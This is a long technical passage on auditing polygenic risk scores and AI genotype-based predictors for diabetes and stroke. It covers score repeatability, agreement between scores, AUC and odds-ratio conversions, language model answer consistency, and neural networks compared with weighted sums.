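Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much polygenic scores vary when the same person's DNA is genotyped repeatedly, in *Empirical evaluation of analytic validity of polygenic scores*. Two research groups in Brisbane had for years included DNA from the same few people in their genotyping batches to catch faulty arrays, which left repeated data on six people. The laboratories had genotyped two of them 64 and 44 times on three similar arrays, and the other four between 34 and 106 times on a single array. The team, from Queensland and Oxford, calculated 115 scores from the repeated data, 32 of them for diseases. Most of the scores used 7.4 million variants.

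The results were very consistent. One person's percentile for height varied by a third of a point over 64 repeats. Across all 115 scores, the same person's percentile varied by less than two points on average, even between different arrays.

Changing the imputation panel made more difference. One widely used panel lacked 53 of the 7.4 million variants, and another lacked 211,126, or 2.9%. The median gap between the two versions of a person's score was 0.16 SD, but it was much larger for a few traits, including glaucoma. When the researchers restricted both versions to shared variants, the average gap was 0.08 SD, so most of the large differences came from missing variants rather than misread ones. The comparison does not show that the first panel is better, because the researchers had derived the weights from data imputed with it.

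The number of missing variants is a poor guide to the damage, since losing one variant with a large effect can matter more than losing thousands with tiny effects. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a quality statistic for each person and each score:

PGS:QS = variance from the variants available for this person / variance from all variants in the score

If the variants are independent, each contributes 2p(1 − p)β², where p is the risk allele's frequency and β its weight. The three invented variants contribute 0.0378, 0.0050 and 0.0012. A sample that lacks variant 1 has a quality of 0.14, and one that lacks variant 3 has 0.97. The researchers recommend flagging any result below 0.98, but note that this threshold may need confirmation in other data. They also provide an algorithm, PGS-impute, that transfers the weight of missing variants to correlated neighbours, which removed most of the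 differences between the two panels.

A person's percentile can also change with the comparison cohort, even when the raw score stays the same. One person's height score was at the 1st percentile against a Dutch cohort and the 16th against an Australian one, although both cohorts had European ancestry. Height was the extreme case, but the average shift across three people and all 115 scores was 4.2 percentile points, still more than the laboratory variation.

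These results probably reflect good conditions, since all six people had European ancestry and their DNA came from cell lines, which yield high-quality samples. Customers who post saliva to a company may get less consistent results. The method of reading DNA can also affect the scores. In 46 other samples, the researchers compared arrays with low-coverage sequencing, a cheap method that reads each position about once. Scores from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.97, but the correlation for coeliac disease was 0.79, because that score depends heavily on a region of immune genes that is difficult to impute.

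### Why equal accuracy allows disagreement

AUC does not depend on which cases a system ranks correctly, as four invented people show.

| Person | Developed diabetes? | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 90 | 50 |
| Q | Yes | 50 | 90 |
| R | No | 60 | 20 |
| S | No | 20 | 60 |

Each score ranks the person with diabetes higher in three of the four pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But a clinic that follows up only the top scorer would contact P under Score 1 and Q under Score 2.

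In large populations, ordinary estimation error has the same effect. Suppose two scores each correlate at 0.7 with true genetic susceptibility, and their errors are independent. The scores are equally accurate, but their correlation with each other is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they follow a bell curve, only about a third of the people in the top tenth on one are also in the top tenth on the other.

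Published type 2 diabetes scores often disagree about who is at high risk. In the preprint of *Instability of high polygenic risk classification and mitigation by integrative scoring* (2025), Misra and colleagues calculated 129 scores for 236,393 participants in All of Us, a diverse US research cohort. They kept the best score from each of 39 publications and labelled the top 10% on each as high risk. For a typical pair of scores, 18% of the people labelled high risk by at least one score were labelled high risk by both. This means that about 31% of the people labelled high risk by one score were also labelled high risk by the other, compared with 10% by chance. Some of the older scores were weak, which explains part of the disagreement, but this overlap was still only about 41% among the five most recent publications.

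*Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared scores that were more evenly matched. Two breast cancer scores, built largely from the same association data, had AUCs of 0.638 and 0.641 when combined with age. Of the women in the top 1% on the older score, only 23% were in the top 1% on the newer one. Most of the others were still in the top fifth, so the cutoff exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, 53 of the about 1,700 women fell below the 60th percentile on the newer score, including three in the bottom fifth.

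The preprint *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* (Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for heart disease on a larger scale. It identified 48 scores that performed about equally well in 171,095 people. For 84% of participants, at least one score was in the top fifth and at least one in the bottom fifth. Such disagreement is more likely among 48 scores than between two, so a fairer figure is the agreement between the two scores whose performance was statistically indistinguishable, which was about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

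### Whether the disagreement contains information

When scores disagree about a person, each may be capturing a different part of that person's risk, or they may all be measuring the same thing with different errors. *Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment* tested this with 16 equally accurate scores in 4,137 people, 478 of whom later had a cardiovascular event. A typical person's percentile varied by ±18 points across the scores. This disagreement was mostly error, since it was about as large as chance would produce if the scores shared one signal, and almost all the predictive power was in the part they shared.

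That error changed people's clinical risk categories. When the researchers added the scores one at a time to SCORE2-OP, a clinical calculator of cardiovascular risk, 55% of participants were classified as low risk with one score and high risk with another. The changes were concentrated near the guideline cutoffs and far exceeded those caused by errors in measuring blood pressure.

Misra and colleagues favour combining scores. They added each new publication's diabetes scores to a weighted combination of all the earlier ones. The high-risk groups of two such combinations typically overlapped by about 78%, compared with 31% for single scores. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each combination contains the scores in the previous one. But the combinations also predicted better, with the median odds ratio for the top 10% rising from 1.86 to 2.49. Averaging reduces independent errors.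 In the example above, the average of the two scores would have a correlation of 0.81 with true susceptibility instead of 0.7. HealthDay (2026) reported a follow-up in which Misra's group built combined scores for eight conditions, including type 2 diabetes.

### Retraining and updating an AI model

A trained neural network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same genotype file, apart from tiny rounding differences. But developers usually start training with random weights and present the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Training again with another seed therefore produces a different network. The two networks may have nearly the same AUC and still give some people quite different risks.

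Weighted sums can also depend on a random seed. PRS-CS uses random numbers to estimate weights, but researchers then publish one fixed list. An AI developer can similarly freeze one network, which makes its answers repeatable but no more accurate. To find out how much the answers depend on the seed, the developer has to train several networks on the same data with different seeds and compare their predictions for the same people. If the predictions differ widely, averaging them should help, as it does with polygenic scores.

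Neural networks may predict risk better than a simple sum when variants are missing. *Exploring the application of deep learning methods for polygenic risk score estimation* (2025) trained networks to reproduce existing scores. For one set of missing variants, the network's AUC was 0.847, compared with 0.798 for the ordinary score. The network may do better because it uses correlated neighbouring variants, which PGS-impute also does for a weighted sum.

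Updates change people's results too. Lin and colleagues point out that any improvement in a score's weights will re-rank people. There is no obvious final version to wait for, since *A harmonized benchmarking framework for implementation-aware evaluation* found that the best of its 46 tools differed by trait. A report should therefore name the exact version of the model and the comparison population, so that a doctor can find out why a result changed.

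### Asking a language model twice

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so its answer to the same question can vary. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (2025) takes two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance, such as different prompts. Shyr, Ren and colleagues gave three older models 608 medical cases with five prompts each and ran every combination 100 times. Neither property correlated with diagnostic accuracy, so a consistent answer is not necessarily correct.

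The researchers scored consistency by how similar the answers were in meaning. That suits diagnoses, but two otherwise identical reports might score as almost the same even if one gives a risk of 8% and the other 18%. For risk predictions, auditors should compare the numbers directly.

Overall accuracy can hide inconsistency here too. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* exam, GPT-3.5 scored 60% to 62% on five attempts, but 21% to 33% of its responses changed from one attempt to the next. Consistency also varies widely between systems. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one cancer study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across identical queries, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. These figures come from old models and should not be applied to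 current ones.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist repeatedly asked ChatGPT Health to grade his heart health from the same records, and the grades ranged from F to B. Claude's grades ranged from C to B−. OpenAI could not replicate the swings, and Anthropic said that chatbot outputs inherently vary. This was one man's experience and did not involve genetic data.

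There seems to be no good published test of how consistently chatbots read genotype files or explain polygenic scores. The closest is *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, which covers thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Three of the four models matched human experts at interpreting test reports, but all four scored below the experts at estimating genetic risk. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested newer models on 100 questions but asked each only once per language, so it measured accuracy rather than repeatability.

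An AI agent that searches the PGS Catalog may also select different diabetes scores on different runs, and the user's risk category may change as a result. Specifying one score in advance removes this problem. A conventional program can then calculate the result, leaving the language model only to explain it.

### Tests for an audit

An auditor should change one thing at a time, using the same people and risk categories throughout.

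| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing; for a chatbot, start a new conversation | Genotype file, question, model version |
| Reword | The wording of the question | Genotype file, model version |
| Re-genotype | A second DNA sample, then a different array or imputation panel | Person, model version |
| Retrain | The random seed | Training data, model design |
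| Update | The model version | Genotype file, question |
| Compare | The system, for one with a similar AUC | Genotype file, outcome, risk period |

The main result of each test is the share of people who change category. The auditor should also report it separately for people who started in the high-risk group, because the overall share can be misleading. If two scores each label 100 of 1,000 people as high risk, with 31 in common, then 138 people change category and the scores agree on 86% of everyone. But 69 of the 100 people at high risk on the first score lose that label on the second. Two unrelated scores would agree on about 82% of people, because neither would put most people in the high-risk group.

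The auditor should also report how much the predicted risks changed, since someone whose prediction goes from 9.9% to 10.1% may cross a cutoff without any meaningful change in risk.

Testing whether a language model gives consistent answers takes many reruns. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times, ideally on different dates and after major updates. That will catch a very unstable system, but if a person's category changes in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59% chance of all giving the same answer. With 30 runs, the chance is 4%. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, treatment suggestions changed when researchers reran identical prompts, and the paper advises recording the prompts, settings and model version.

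Outsiders can run most of these tests through an API, as long as the company keeps the old version available after an update. But only the developer can retrain a proprietary model, so the auditor has to request predictions for the same people from several training runs.

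## Discrimination between people who develop diabetes and people who do not

Discrimination is how well predictions rank people who get the disease above people who do not. A system can give the same person the same answer every time and still rank people badly. Researchers use several measures of discrimination, and the same score can look weak or impressive depending on which measure they report.

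### Four measures

The D-PRISM results for people of European ancestry include all four common measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the full model | A random case with a random non-case, using the score, age, sex and principal components | 0.69 to 0.76, depending on the cohort |
| Incremental AUC | The full model with the same model minus the score | 0.07 to 0.14 |
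| Odds ratio per SD | People one SD apart on the score | 2.36 |
| Extreme-percentile odds ratio | The top 2.5% of scores with the middle half | 6.25 |

All four describe people who already had diabetes when the researchers tested the score. Predicting who will develop it later is a different task, which Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues tested separately in a smaller group.

AUC does not depend on how many cases and non-cases a study includes. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* explains that this is because AUC is calculated from the share of cases above a cutoff and the share of non-cases above it, each within its own group. This makes studies easier to compare, but it also means that AUC does not show how common the disease is. AUC also reflects only the order of the predictions, as *Predictive accuracy of combined genetic and environmental risk scores*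 points out, so it would stay the same if a company doubled every risk it reported.

Incremental AUC isolates what the score adds, but the result depends heavily on how good the rest of the model was.

The odds ratio per SD measures how strongly the score is associated with diabetes, but it does not directly show how much the scores of cases and non-cases overlap. Even a predictor with a very large odds ratio can classify people poorly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the example of a yes-or-no genetic marker with an odds ratio of 10, which would flag 29% of people without the disease if it detected 80% of cases.

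Comparisons between extreme percentiles are the easiest to inflate, because the researcher chooses both groups. In *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023) calculated that the same typical score for coronary artery disease would give an odds ratio of 3 between the top and bottom quarters, 5 between the top and bottom tenths, and 13 between the top and bottom hundredths.

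### Converting an odds ratio into an AUC

Polygenic scores roughly follow a bell curve among people with the disease and another among people without it. Suppose the two curves have the same spread, and the average case scores d SDs higher than the average non-case. Pick one person from each group and subtract the non-case's score from the case's. The difference follows a bell curve with mean d and SD √2, and the case ranks higher whenever it is above zero. The probability of that is the AUC:

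AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. *Genomic Prediction of 16 Complex Disease Risks* gives a more general version for curves of unequal spread, which divides the difference in means by √(σ₁² + σ₀²).

With equal spreads, the odds of disease rise by the same factor, e to the power d, for each SD of the score. That factor is the odds ratio per SD, so d = ln OR and

AUC = Φ(ln OR / √2)

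The natural logarithm of an odds ratio of 2.36 is 0.859. Dividing by 1.414 gives 0.607, and Φ(0.607) gives an AUC of about 0.73. D-PRISM's odds ratio of 1.73 in people of African ancestry gives an AUC of about 0.65. These AUCs are approximate, partly because the researchers adjusted the odds ratios for age, sex and principal components.

The same curves give the detection rate, or sensitivity. If the cutoff is z SDs above the average non-case, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(z) and the detection rate is 1 − Φ(z − ln OR).

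| Odds ratio per SD | AUC | Cases detected at 5% false positives | Cases detected at 2.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.61 | 11% | 6% |
| 1.73 | 0.65 | 14% | 8% |
| 2.36 | 0.73 | 22% | 14% |
| 2.82 | 0.77 | 27% | 18% |
| 12.00 | 0.96 | 80% | 70% |

Hingorani and colleagues applied this kind of conversion to 926 scores for 310 diseases in the PGS Catalog and found a median detection rate of 11% at a 5% false-positive rate. By this calculation, the D-PRISM score's detection rate in Europeans is about twice that, but still far below the 80% that Hingorani and colleagues regard as useful for screening.

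Published AUCs may overstate how well a polygenic score discriminates on its own. In their results, the median detection rate was 9% when they calculated it from odds ratios per SD, but 14% when they calculated it from AUCs. Differences in the diseases covered may account for some of the gap, but another likely reason is that many published AUCs include age and sex as well as the score.

### A sevenfold risk that misses most cases

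D-PRISM's highest odds ratio for an extreme percentile was 7.47, in people of Admixed American ancestry. A score with an odds ratio that high can still miss about 90% of cases.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1,000 will develop diabetes, including 8% of those in the middle half of the score distribution. A risk of 8% is odds of 0.087. If people in the top 2.5% have seven times those odds, their odds are 0.61, which is a risk of 38%, less than five times the risk in the middle half. About 95 of the 250 people in the top 2.5% will therefore develop diabetes, and 155 will not.

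The detection rate is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%, and the false-positive rate is 155 out of 9,000, or 1.7%. The other 905 cases are below the cutoff, including about 400 in the middle half, which has a much lower risk but 20 times as many people as the group above the cutoff. Even a perfect score could detect only a quarter of the cases with this cutoff, because only 250 people are above it.

eMERGE, a US research network that returns polygenic results to participants, uses the score Ge and colleagues published in 2022 to label about 2% of people as high risk for type 2 diabetes. Hingorani (2025) calculates in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* that this cutoff misses 94% of cases.

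The detection rates support the conclusion that a high-risk label cannot find most future cases, but not Hingorani's broader conclusion that polygenic scores have no value in preventing disease. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues see another use for the scores, in finding high-risk people whom doctors would otherwise overlook because they are young or lean. For that use, the detection rate matters less than how many of the flagged people develop diabetes and whether doctors would have identified them anyway. Anyone who advertises a sevenfold risk should still publish the detection rate next to it.

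### How age and sex raise the headline AUC

Type 2 diabetes and stroke both become more common with age, so a model that uses only age can have a respectable AUC. A model that adds a weak genetic score to age can also have a respectable AUC, even though most of it comes from age.

The PGS Catalog lists several evaluations of one stroke score with 3.2 million variants. In one cohort, the score alone had an AUC of 0.582. With age, sex, blood pressure and other clinical factors, the AUC was 0.685 in the same people. In an East Asian cohort of 87,682 people, a full model with the score, age, sex and principal components had an AUC of 0.763, but the score contributed only 0.001 of that. In another East Asian cohort, the full model had an AUC of 0.641, and the score contributed 0.007. Comparing only the full models' AUCs would wrongly suggest that the score worked better in the first East Asian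 cohort, where it contributed less.

The bell-curve model also shows why incremental AUC is hard to compare between studies. If the genetic score and the other factors are independent, their separations combine as d = √(d₁² + d₂²). The table below shows the effect of adding a score with an odds ratio of 2.36 per SD to three starting models.

| AUC without the score | AUC with the score | Incremental AUC |
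|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The score is equally strong in every row. A study that recruits people aged 20 to 80 will usually have a better starting model than one that recruits only 50-year-olds, because age varies more among its participants. Its headline AUC will therefore be higher and its incremental AUC lower.

### MetaGeno

MetaGeno is a transformer that predicts ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. In *MetaGeno*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported an AUC of 0.809 in UK Biobank. They also reported that people in the top 1% of predicted risk had only 2.14 times the stroke hazard of people in the middle tenth, which is difficult to reconcile with that AUC. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and for an uncommon disease it is close to a ratio of risks.

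The network uses 3,375 variants from six published polygenic scores, for stroke and five related conditions, including type 2 diabetes. Only 32 of the variants come from the stroke score. The network receives the number of copies of each variant a person carries, but not the published weights, and learns to predict all six conditions together. Yang and colleagues do not list age or sex among the inputs. If they had included age, it would have explained much of the AUC. Participants with stroke had a mean age of 62.1 (SD 6.5), and those without had a mean age of 56.8 (SD 8.0). Assuming ages are normally distributed in each group, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.70.

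The data came from 11,584 people with stroke and 460,985 without, all of European ancestry. The team trained the network on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating through five splits. For training, they used equal numbers of people with and without stroke.

Balanced samples inflate precision (positive predictive value) but not AUC. Yang and colleagues report a precision of 0.78 with 78% of cases detected. Together with the AUC, these figures suggest that the test sample was roughly balanced too, and that about 22% of the people without stroke were flagged. In the full cohort, where 2.5% had a stroke, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 8%.

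Among the baselines for MetaGeno, an ordinary PRS had an AUC of 0.650 and LDpred had 0.690. Lasso regression, which also computes a weighted sum but learns its weights from the participants, reached 0.734. Lasso therefore achieved more than half of MetaGeno's improvement over the ordinary PRS without a neural network.

The baselines are surprisingly good. The stroke score with 3.2 million variants had an AUC of 0.582 on its own in one cohort, and a similar statistic was 0.585 in another cohort when the model also included sex. If the ordinary PRS does much better than that in this study, the test may have made the task easier for every method.

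Yang and colleagues calculated the hazard ratios by grouping the validation participants by predicted risk. The bell-curve model gives the AUC that each ratio would imply.

| Reported result | Implied AUC |
|---|---|
| AUC of 0.809 | 0.81 |
| C-index of 0.698 (an AUC-like measure that accounts for when strokes occur) | about 0.70 |
| Hazard ratio of 2.14, top 1% against the middle tenth | 0.58 |
| Hazard ratio of 1.22, top third against the bottom third | 0.53 |

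An AUC of 0.809 would imply a risk more than 20 times higher in the top 1% of scores than in the middle tenth, and about 16 times higher in the top third than in the bottom third. For comparison, the D-PRISM diabetes score has an implied AUC of 0.73 in Europeans. When Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues followed people without diabetes, the score's hazard ratio for the top third against the bottom third was 5.26.

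Even if a neural network's outputs don't follow a bell curve, that cannot explain the gap. The hazard ratios for the thirds were 1, 1.14 and 1.22, so the thirds contained roughly 30%, 34% and 36% of the strokes. The AUC could not exceed about 0.69 even if the network ranked everyone perfectly within each third.

The two sets of results must therefore come from different people, different adjustments or different versions of the predictions, unless one of them is wrong. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which. The hazard ratios are consistent with those of earlier stroke scores, but the AUC is much higher than theirs. MetaGeno also reached an AUC of 0.764 in about 16,000 participants of All of Us, where people with and without stroke differed by only two years in average age. This is evidence that the high AUC is not specific to UK Biobank, but Yang and colleagues report no hazard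 ratios for All of Us to compare it with.

The paper also compares groups that differ in both genetic and clinical risk. Among people in the top tenth of predicted risk who had both high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), 4.0% had a stroke by age 80, compared with 1.2% of people in the bottom tenth who had neither condition. Among people in the top tenth with neither condition, the figure was 1.9%, about 1.6 times that of the bottom tenth. The two conditions accounted for the rest of the more than threefold difference. The "nearly five-fold" increase in the paper's abstract comes from a similar comparison that also includes family history.

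MetaGeno may still predict stroke better than a PRS. To measure the difference, an auditor would need to calculate the AUC and the hazard ratios from the same list of test participants' individual predictions and outcomes. The code is public, so researchers with access to UK Biobank could attempt this.

### The comparison an audit needs

An auditor should compare two models in the same people and with the same covariates, one with the genetic prediction and one without. Both models should treat age in the same way, because if only one treats it flexibly, the effect of age could be mistaken for a genetic contribution. The auditor should estimate the covariates' weights in people outside the test group.

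Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues followed this approach when they compared their score with 55 earlier ones in All of Us. Among participants of European ancestry, their score had an incremental AUC of 0.143, compared with 0.123 for the best earlier score. Because the people and covariates were the same, the difference comes from the scores.

Measuring how much genotypes improve discrimination is harder for an AI system that takes in age and genotype together, because it has no separate genetic score to remove. The developer can train a second version without the genotypes. An outsider with only API access can swap genotype files between people of the same age, sex and ancestry group, then measure how far the AUC falls. The drop shows how much this system relies on the genotypes, but it may overstate what they add, because a system trained without them might have made better use of the other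 inputs.

Each AUC needs a confidence interval, and so does the difference between them. With 100 cases and 900 non-cases, an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.79, which includes both mediocre and good scores. The interval for the difference is usually narrower, because the same people contribute to both AUCs. An auditor can estimate it by drawing random samples from the test participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both AUCs each time. The same resampling gives intervals for the detection and false-positive rates at the cutoff the clinic intends to use.

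## Whether neural networks outperform weighted sums

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether neural networks predict disease better than polygenic scores do. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (Kelemen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that published scores outperformed the networks it tested. Dibaeinia and colleagues found that their network, PRSformer, outperformed the best linear methods. The usual argument for networks is that they can learn interactions, which a weighted sum leaves out.

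### Additivity and interactions

A PRS is additive, meaning that each risk allele adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever other alleles the person carries. If two alleles each double the odds, a 5% risk rises to 9.5% with one allele and 17.4% with both. The second allele adds more percentage points than the first, even though both add the same amount to the log-odds.

Epistasis is interaction between genes, in which the effect of one allele depends on another. Kelemen and colleagues distinguish functional epistasis, where parts of the genome depend on each other inside the cell, from statistical epistasis, where the combined effect of variants in a population model differs from the sum of their separate effects. Functional epistasis is common in biology but may produce no measurable differences between people, and only statistical epistasis can improve a risk prediction. In a gene–environment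 interaction, an allele's effect depends on circumstances, so an allele might raise the risk of diabetes only in people with obesity.

In the invented example below, half of a population carries allele A and half carries allele B, independently. Neither allele does anything alone.

| Alleles carried | True risk | Best-fitting weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 3% |
| A only | 5% | 7% |
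| B only | 5% | 7% |
| Both | 20% | 18% |

A GWAS would find that each allele multiplies the odds by about 2.7, because half of each allele's carriers also have the other one. The weighted sum therefore comes fairly close to the true risks. A network could learn those risks exactly, but its AUC would also be 0.68. Both models rank carriers of both alleles highest, and the order of the other three groups doesn't matter because their true risks are equal.

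A neural network ranks people by risk better than a weighted sum does once there are several pairs of alleles that raise risk only when carried together. Someone who carries one allele from each of two pairs gets the same weighted sum as someone with one complete pair, but only the second person has a raised risk.

Linkage disequilibrium can produce the same table without any interaction. Suppose the genotyping array does not measure a third variant, C, whose risk allele raises the risk from 5% to 20% by itself. Suppose also that everyone who inherits both A and B has that allele, and nobody else does. A network trained on A and B will find an apparent interaction, but a weighted sum that included C would predict just as well. Kelemen and colleagues call this a joint tagging effect. They point to an earlier study of gene activity that reported many interactions, which later turned out to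 be false positives of this kind.

If the only goal is prediction, it hardly matters whether a network has found an interaction or a joint tag, as long as it predicts accurately. But a joint tag gives no lasting advantage over a weighted sum, since measuring more variants would give the weighted sum the same information. A joint tag may also fail in a population with different LD.

### Networks against published scores in UK Biobank

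To measure how much non-linearity helps, Kelemen and colleagues trained each network in two versions. A network layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a curved function, called an activation function. Without those functions, the layers collapse into a single set of weights:

XW₁W₂…Wₖ = XW

Here X is the person's genotypes and each W is one layer's weights. The second version is therefore a weighted sum that the researchers trained the same way as the network, and the difference in their performance is the gain from non-linearity.

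They also controlled for joint tagging by multiplying each person's allele counts by PRS weights that already account for LD. The inputs to both versions then contain most of the information joint tagging could provide, so any remaining gain is more likely to come from epistasis.

The first test used simulated traits with 2,000 causal variants, based on the real genotypes of 125,000 UK Biobank participants. The gains below are in r² (the share of variation in the trait that the predictions explain), given as a percentage of a PRS-CS score's r².

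| Simulated trait | LD-aware weights in the input? | Gain from non-linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way interactions only | No | 10.9% |
| Four-way interactions only | Yes | 9.5% |
| Two thirds interactions, one third additive | Yes | 9.4% |
| One third interactions, two thirds additive | Yes | 2.8% |
| Additive only | No | 3.7% |
| Additive only, some causal variants unmeasured | No | 1.6% |
| Additive only, some causal variants unmeasured | Yes | 0.2% |

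The non-linear networks gained 3.7% on a trait that had no interactions. Kelemen and colleagues think these networks used correlated neighbours to estimate the causal effects better. Beating a linear model is therefore weak evidence of epistasis. In the first row, the non-linear networks had an advantage of only about 10%, even though the trait was made entirely of four-way interactions. This agrees with genetic theory, which predicts that additive models capture most of the variation even when interactions are common, much as the weighted sum did with alleles A and B.

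The researchers then tested the networks on 28 real traits, using 75,000 people for training, 25,000 for choosing between models and 25,000 for the final test. The networks had three hidden layers and took in up to 1.19 million variants. The median gain from non-linearity was 6.9% with genotypes alone and 3.8% with environmental and other personal data added, so interactions between genes and environment did not seem to contribute much either.

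The non-linear networks still performed worse than the baselines. Using genotypes alone, they had a median r² that was 93% of the published PRS's. With the additional data, their median r² was 95% of that of an ordinary regression on the PRS and the same data.

For type 2 diabetes, the non-linear network did 10.2% better than its linear version. That gain is small, because 10% more r² would raise the AUC of a score as strong as D-PRISM's in Europeans by about 0.01. It is also uncertain, since the corresponding figures for related traits ranged from −14.6% for fasting glucose to +35% for blood clots in the veins. Across the five heart and metabolic traits, including diabetes, the networks' average performance was 37% below that of the published scores.

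Surprisingly, the networks did worse than the published score even though their inputs already contained its weights. A network that simply added up its inputs would have matched the score. *Exploring the application of deep learning methods for polygenic risk score estimation* found that networks can reproduce existing scores almost perfectly when they train on the scores themselves. Kelemen and colleagues' networks instead had to learn from people's diseases and measurements, which are much noisier, and 75,000 people were probably too few for 1.19 million inputs. The result is good evidence about plain networks at that scale, but weaker evidence about larger datasets or other designs. It is also limited because all the participants had European ancestry and 21 of the 28 traits were cancers.

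### PRSformer's results with five million people

PRSformer had far more data, all from 23andMe customers who had consented to research, according to 23andMe's *Disease Prediction from Million-Scale Individual Genotypes* (2025).

The network first turns each variant into a list of learned numbers that depends on how many copies the person carries. In the code that Dibaeinia and colleagues released, a missing genotype gets its own representation, distinct from the one for zero copies. The variants then pass through a stack of attention layers, which let the representation of one variant depend on others. A standard transformer compares every variant with every other, which for 140,000 variants means about 20 billion comparisons per layer. PRSformer compares each variant only with its neighbours, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of variants. A final layer combines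 the results from all positions into one prediction for each condition.

In this design, the final layer can only add the effects of variants too far apart to interact in the attention layers. PRSformer is therefore best suited to interactions between neighbouring variants, where joint tagging also occurs. Its 140,000 variants must leave many causal variants unmeasured, which makes joint tagging more likely. Some of its non-linear gain may come from LD, and a weighted sum of several million variants might capture that part too.

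Dibaeinia and colleagues compared PRSformer with two kinds of weighted sum: carefully tuned linear models trained on the same individual genotypes, and LDpred2, which used summary statistics from the same cohort. PRSformer significantly outperformed both, but with millions of people even a very small improvement can be statistically significant, so the gain was not necessarily large. Non-linearity helped mainly in samples of more than a million people. Training on several ancestries together also helped the model generalise.

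### Why both results can be right

| | Kelemen and colleagues | Dibaeinia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 125,000 | About 5 million |
| Variants | Up to 1.19 million | About 140,000 |
| Conditions | 28 traits, mostly cancers; includes type 2 diabetes | 18 autoimmune and inflammatory conditions |
| Training | One trait at a time | All conditions together |
| Competing weighted sums | Published scores from other cohorts' GWAS | Linear models and LDpred2 from the same cohort |

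The difference in sample size could explain most of the disagreement. Kelemen and colleagues studied far fewer than the million people at which PRSformer's non-linear advantage emerged, so based on PRSformer's results, we would expect their networks to gain little.

Bell, Cheveralls and colleagues (2025), in *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics*, offer the rule of thumb that deep learning needs at least one sample for every five possible interactions. The 1,289 known diabetes signals form about 830,000 pairs, which would require 166,000 people. All pairs of 140,000 variants would require about 2 billion. A developer can therefore make the problem manageable by selecting variants first, but the known signals are a biased selection because GWAS found them by their individual effects. Restricting the network to interactions between neighbouring variants also helps. Considering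 only pairs within 50 positions of each other (an invented figure) would leave 7 million pairs among the 140,000 variants and require 1.4 million people.

PRSformer is also trained on all its conditions together, so what it learns about one disease can improve its predictions for another. Bell and colleagues likewise found that networks benefit from training on correlated traits. Linear models can use information from related conditions too. *AI-based multi-PRS models outperform classical single-PRS models* added scores for other diseases to the model and compared neural networks with ridge regression, a linear method. Some of PRSformer's lead over linear models might disappear if those models were also given this information.

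The most important choice in an audit is which weighted sum to compare with the network. Comparing methods on the same cohort, as Dibaeinia and colleagues did, shows which one makes better use of a given dataset. But a patient needs the most accurate prediction available, and weighted sums have an advantage in accuracy because researchers can pool summary tables from many cohorts, as the D-PRISM consortium did. A network could therefore be more accurate than a weighted sum built from the same data but less accurate than the best published score.

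An auditor should test three models in the same people: the network, a linear version trained on the same data under the same conditions, and the best published polygenic risk score for the disease. If the network beats its linear version, the developer can retrain both with more variants. If the network's advantage then shrinks, it was probably due to joint tagging.

Neither study settles whether neural networks outperform weighted sums for type 2 diabetes. PRSformer does not predict the disease, and Kelemen and colleagues trained their networks on too little data to show what a larger network could do.

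### Other networks that read genotypes

Researchers had reported gains from networks before 2025, often for immune diseases. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* (Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2023) trained several kinds of network on 413,736 UK Biobank participants and eight traits, including type 2 diabetes. The best design beat lasso regression by 0.04 in AUC for type 1 diabetes, an autoimmune disease. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects in inflammatory bowel disease* (Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues, 2023) reported that a network with few connections, using data on the protein-coding parts of the genome, also beat additive models. *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction* applied Sigurdsson and colleagues' design to five psychiatric disorders, but the network performed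 only about as well as a linear model within the original sample.

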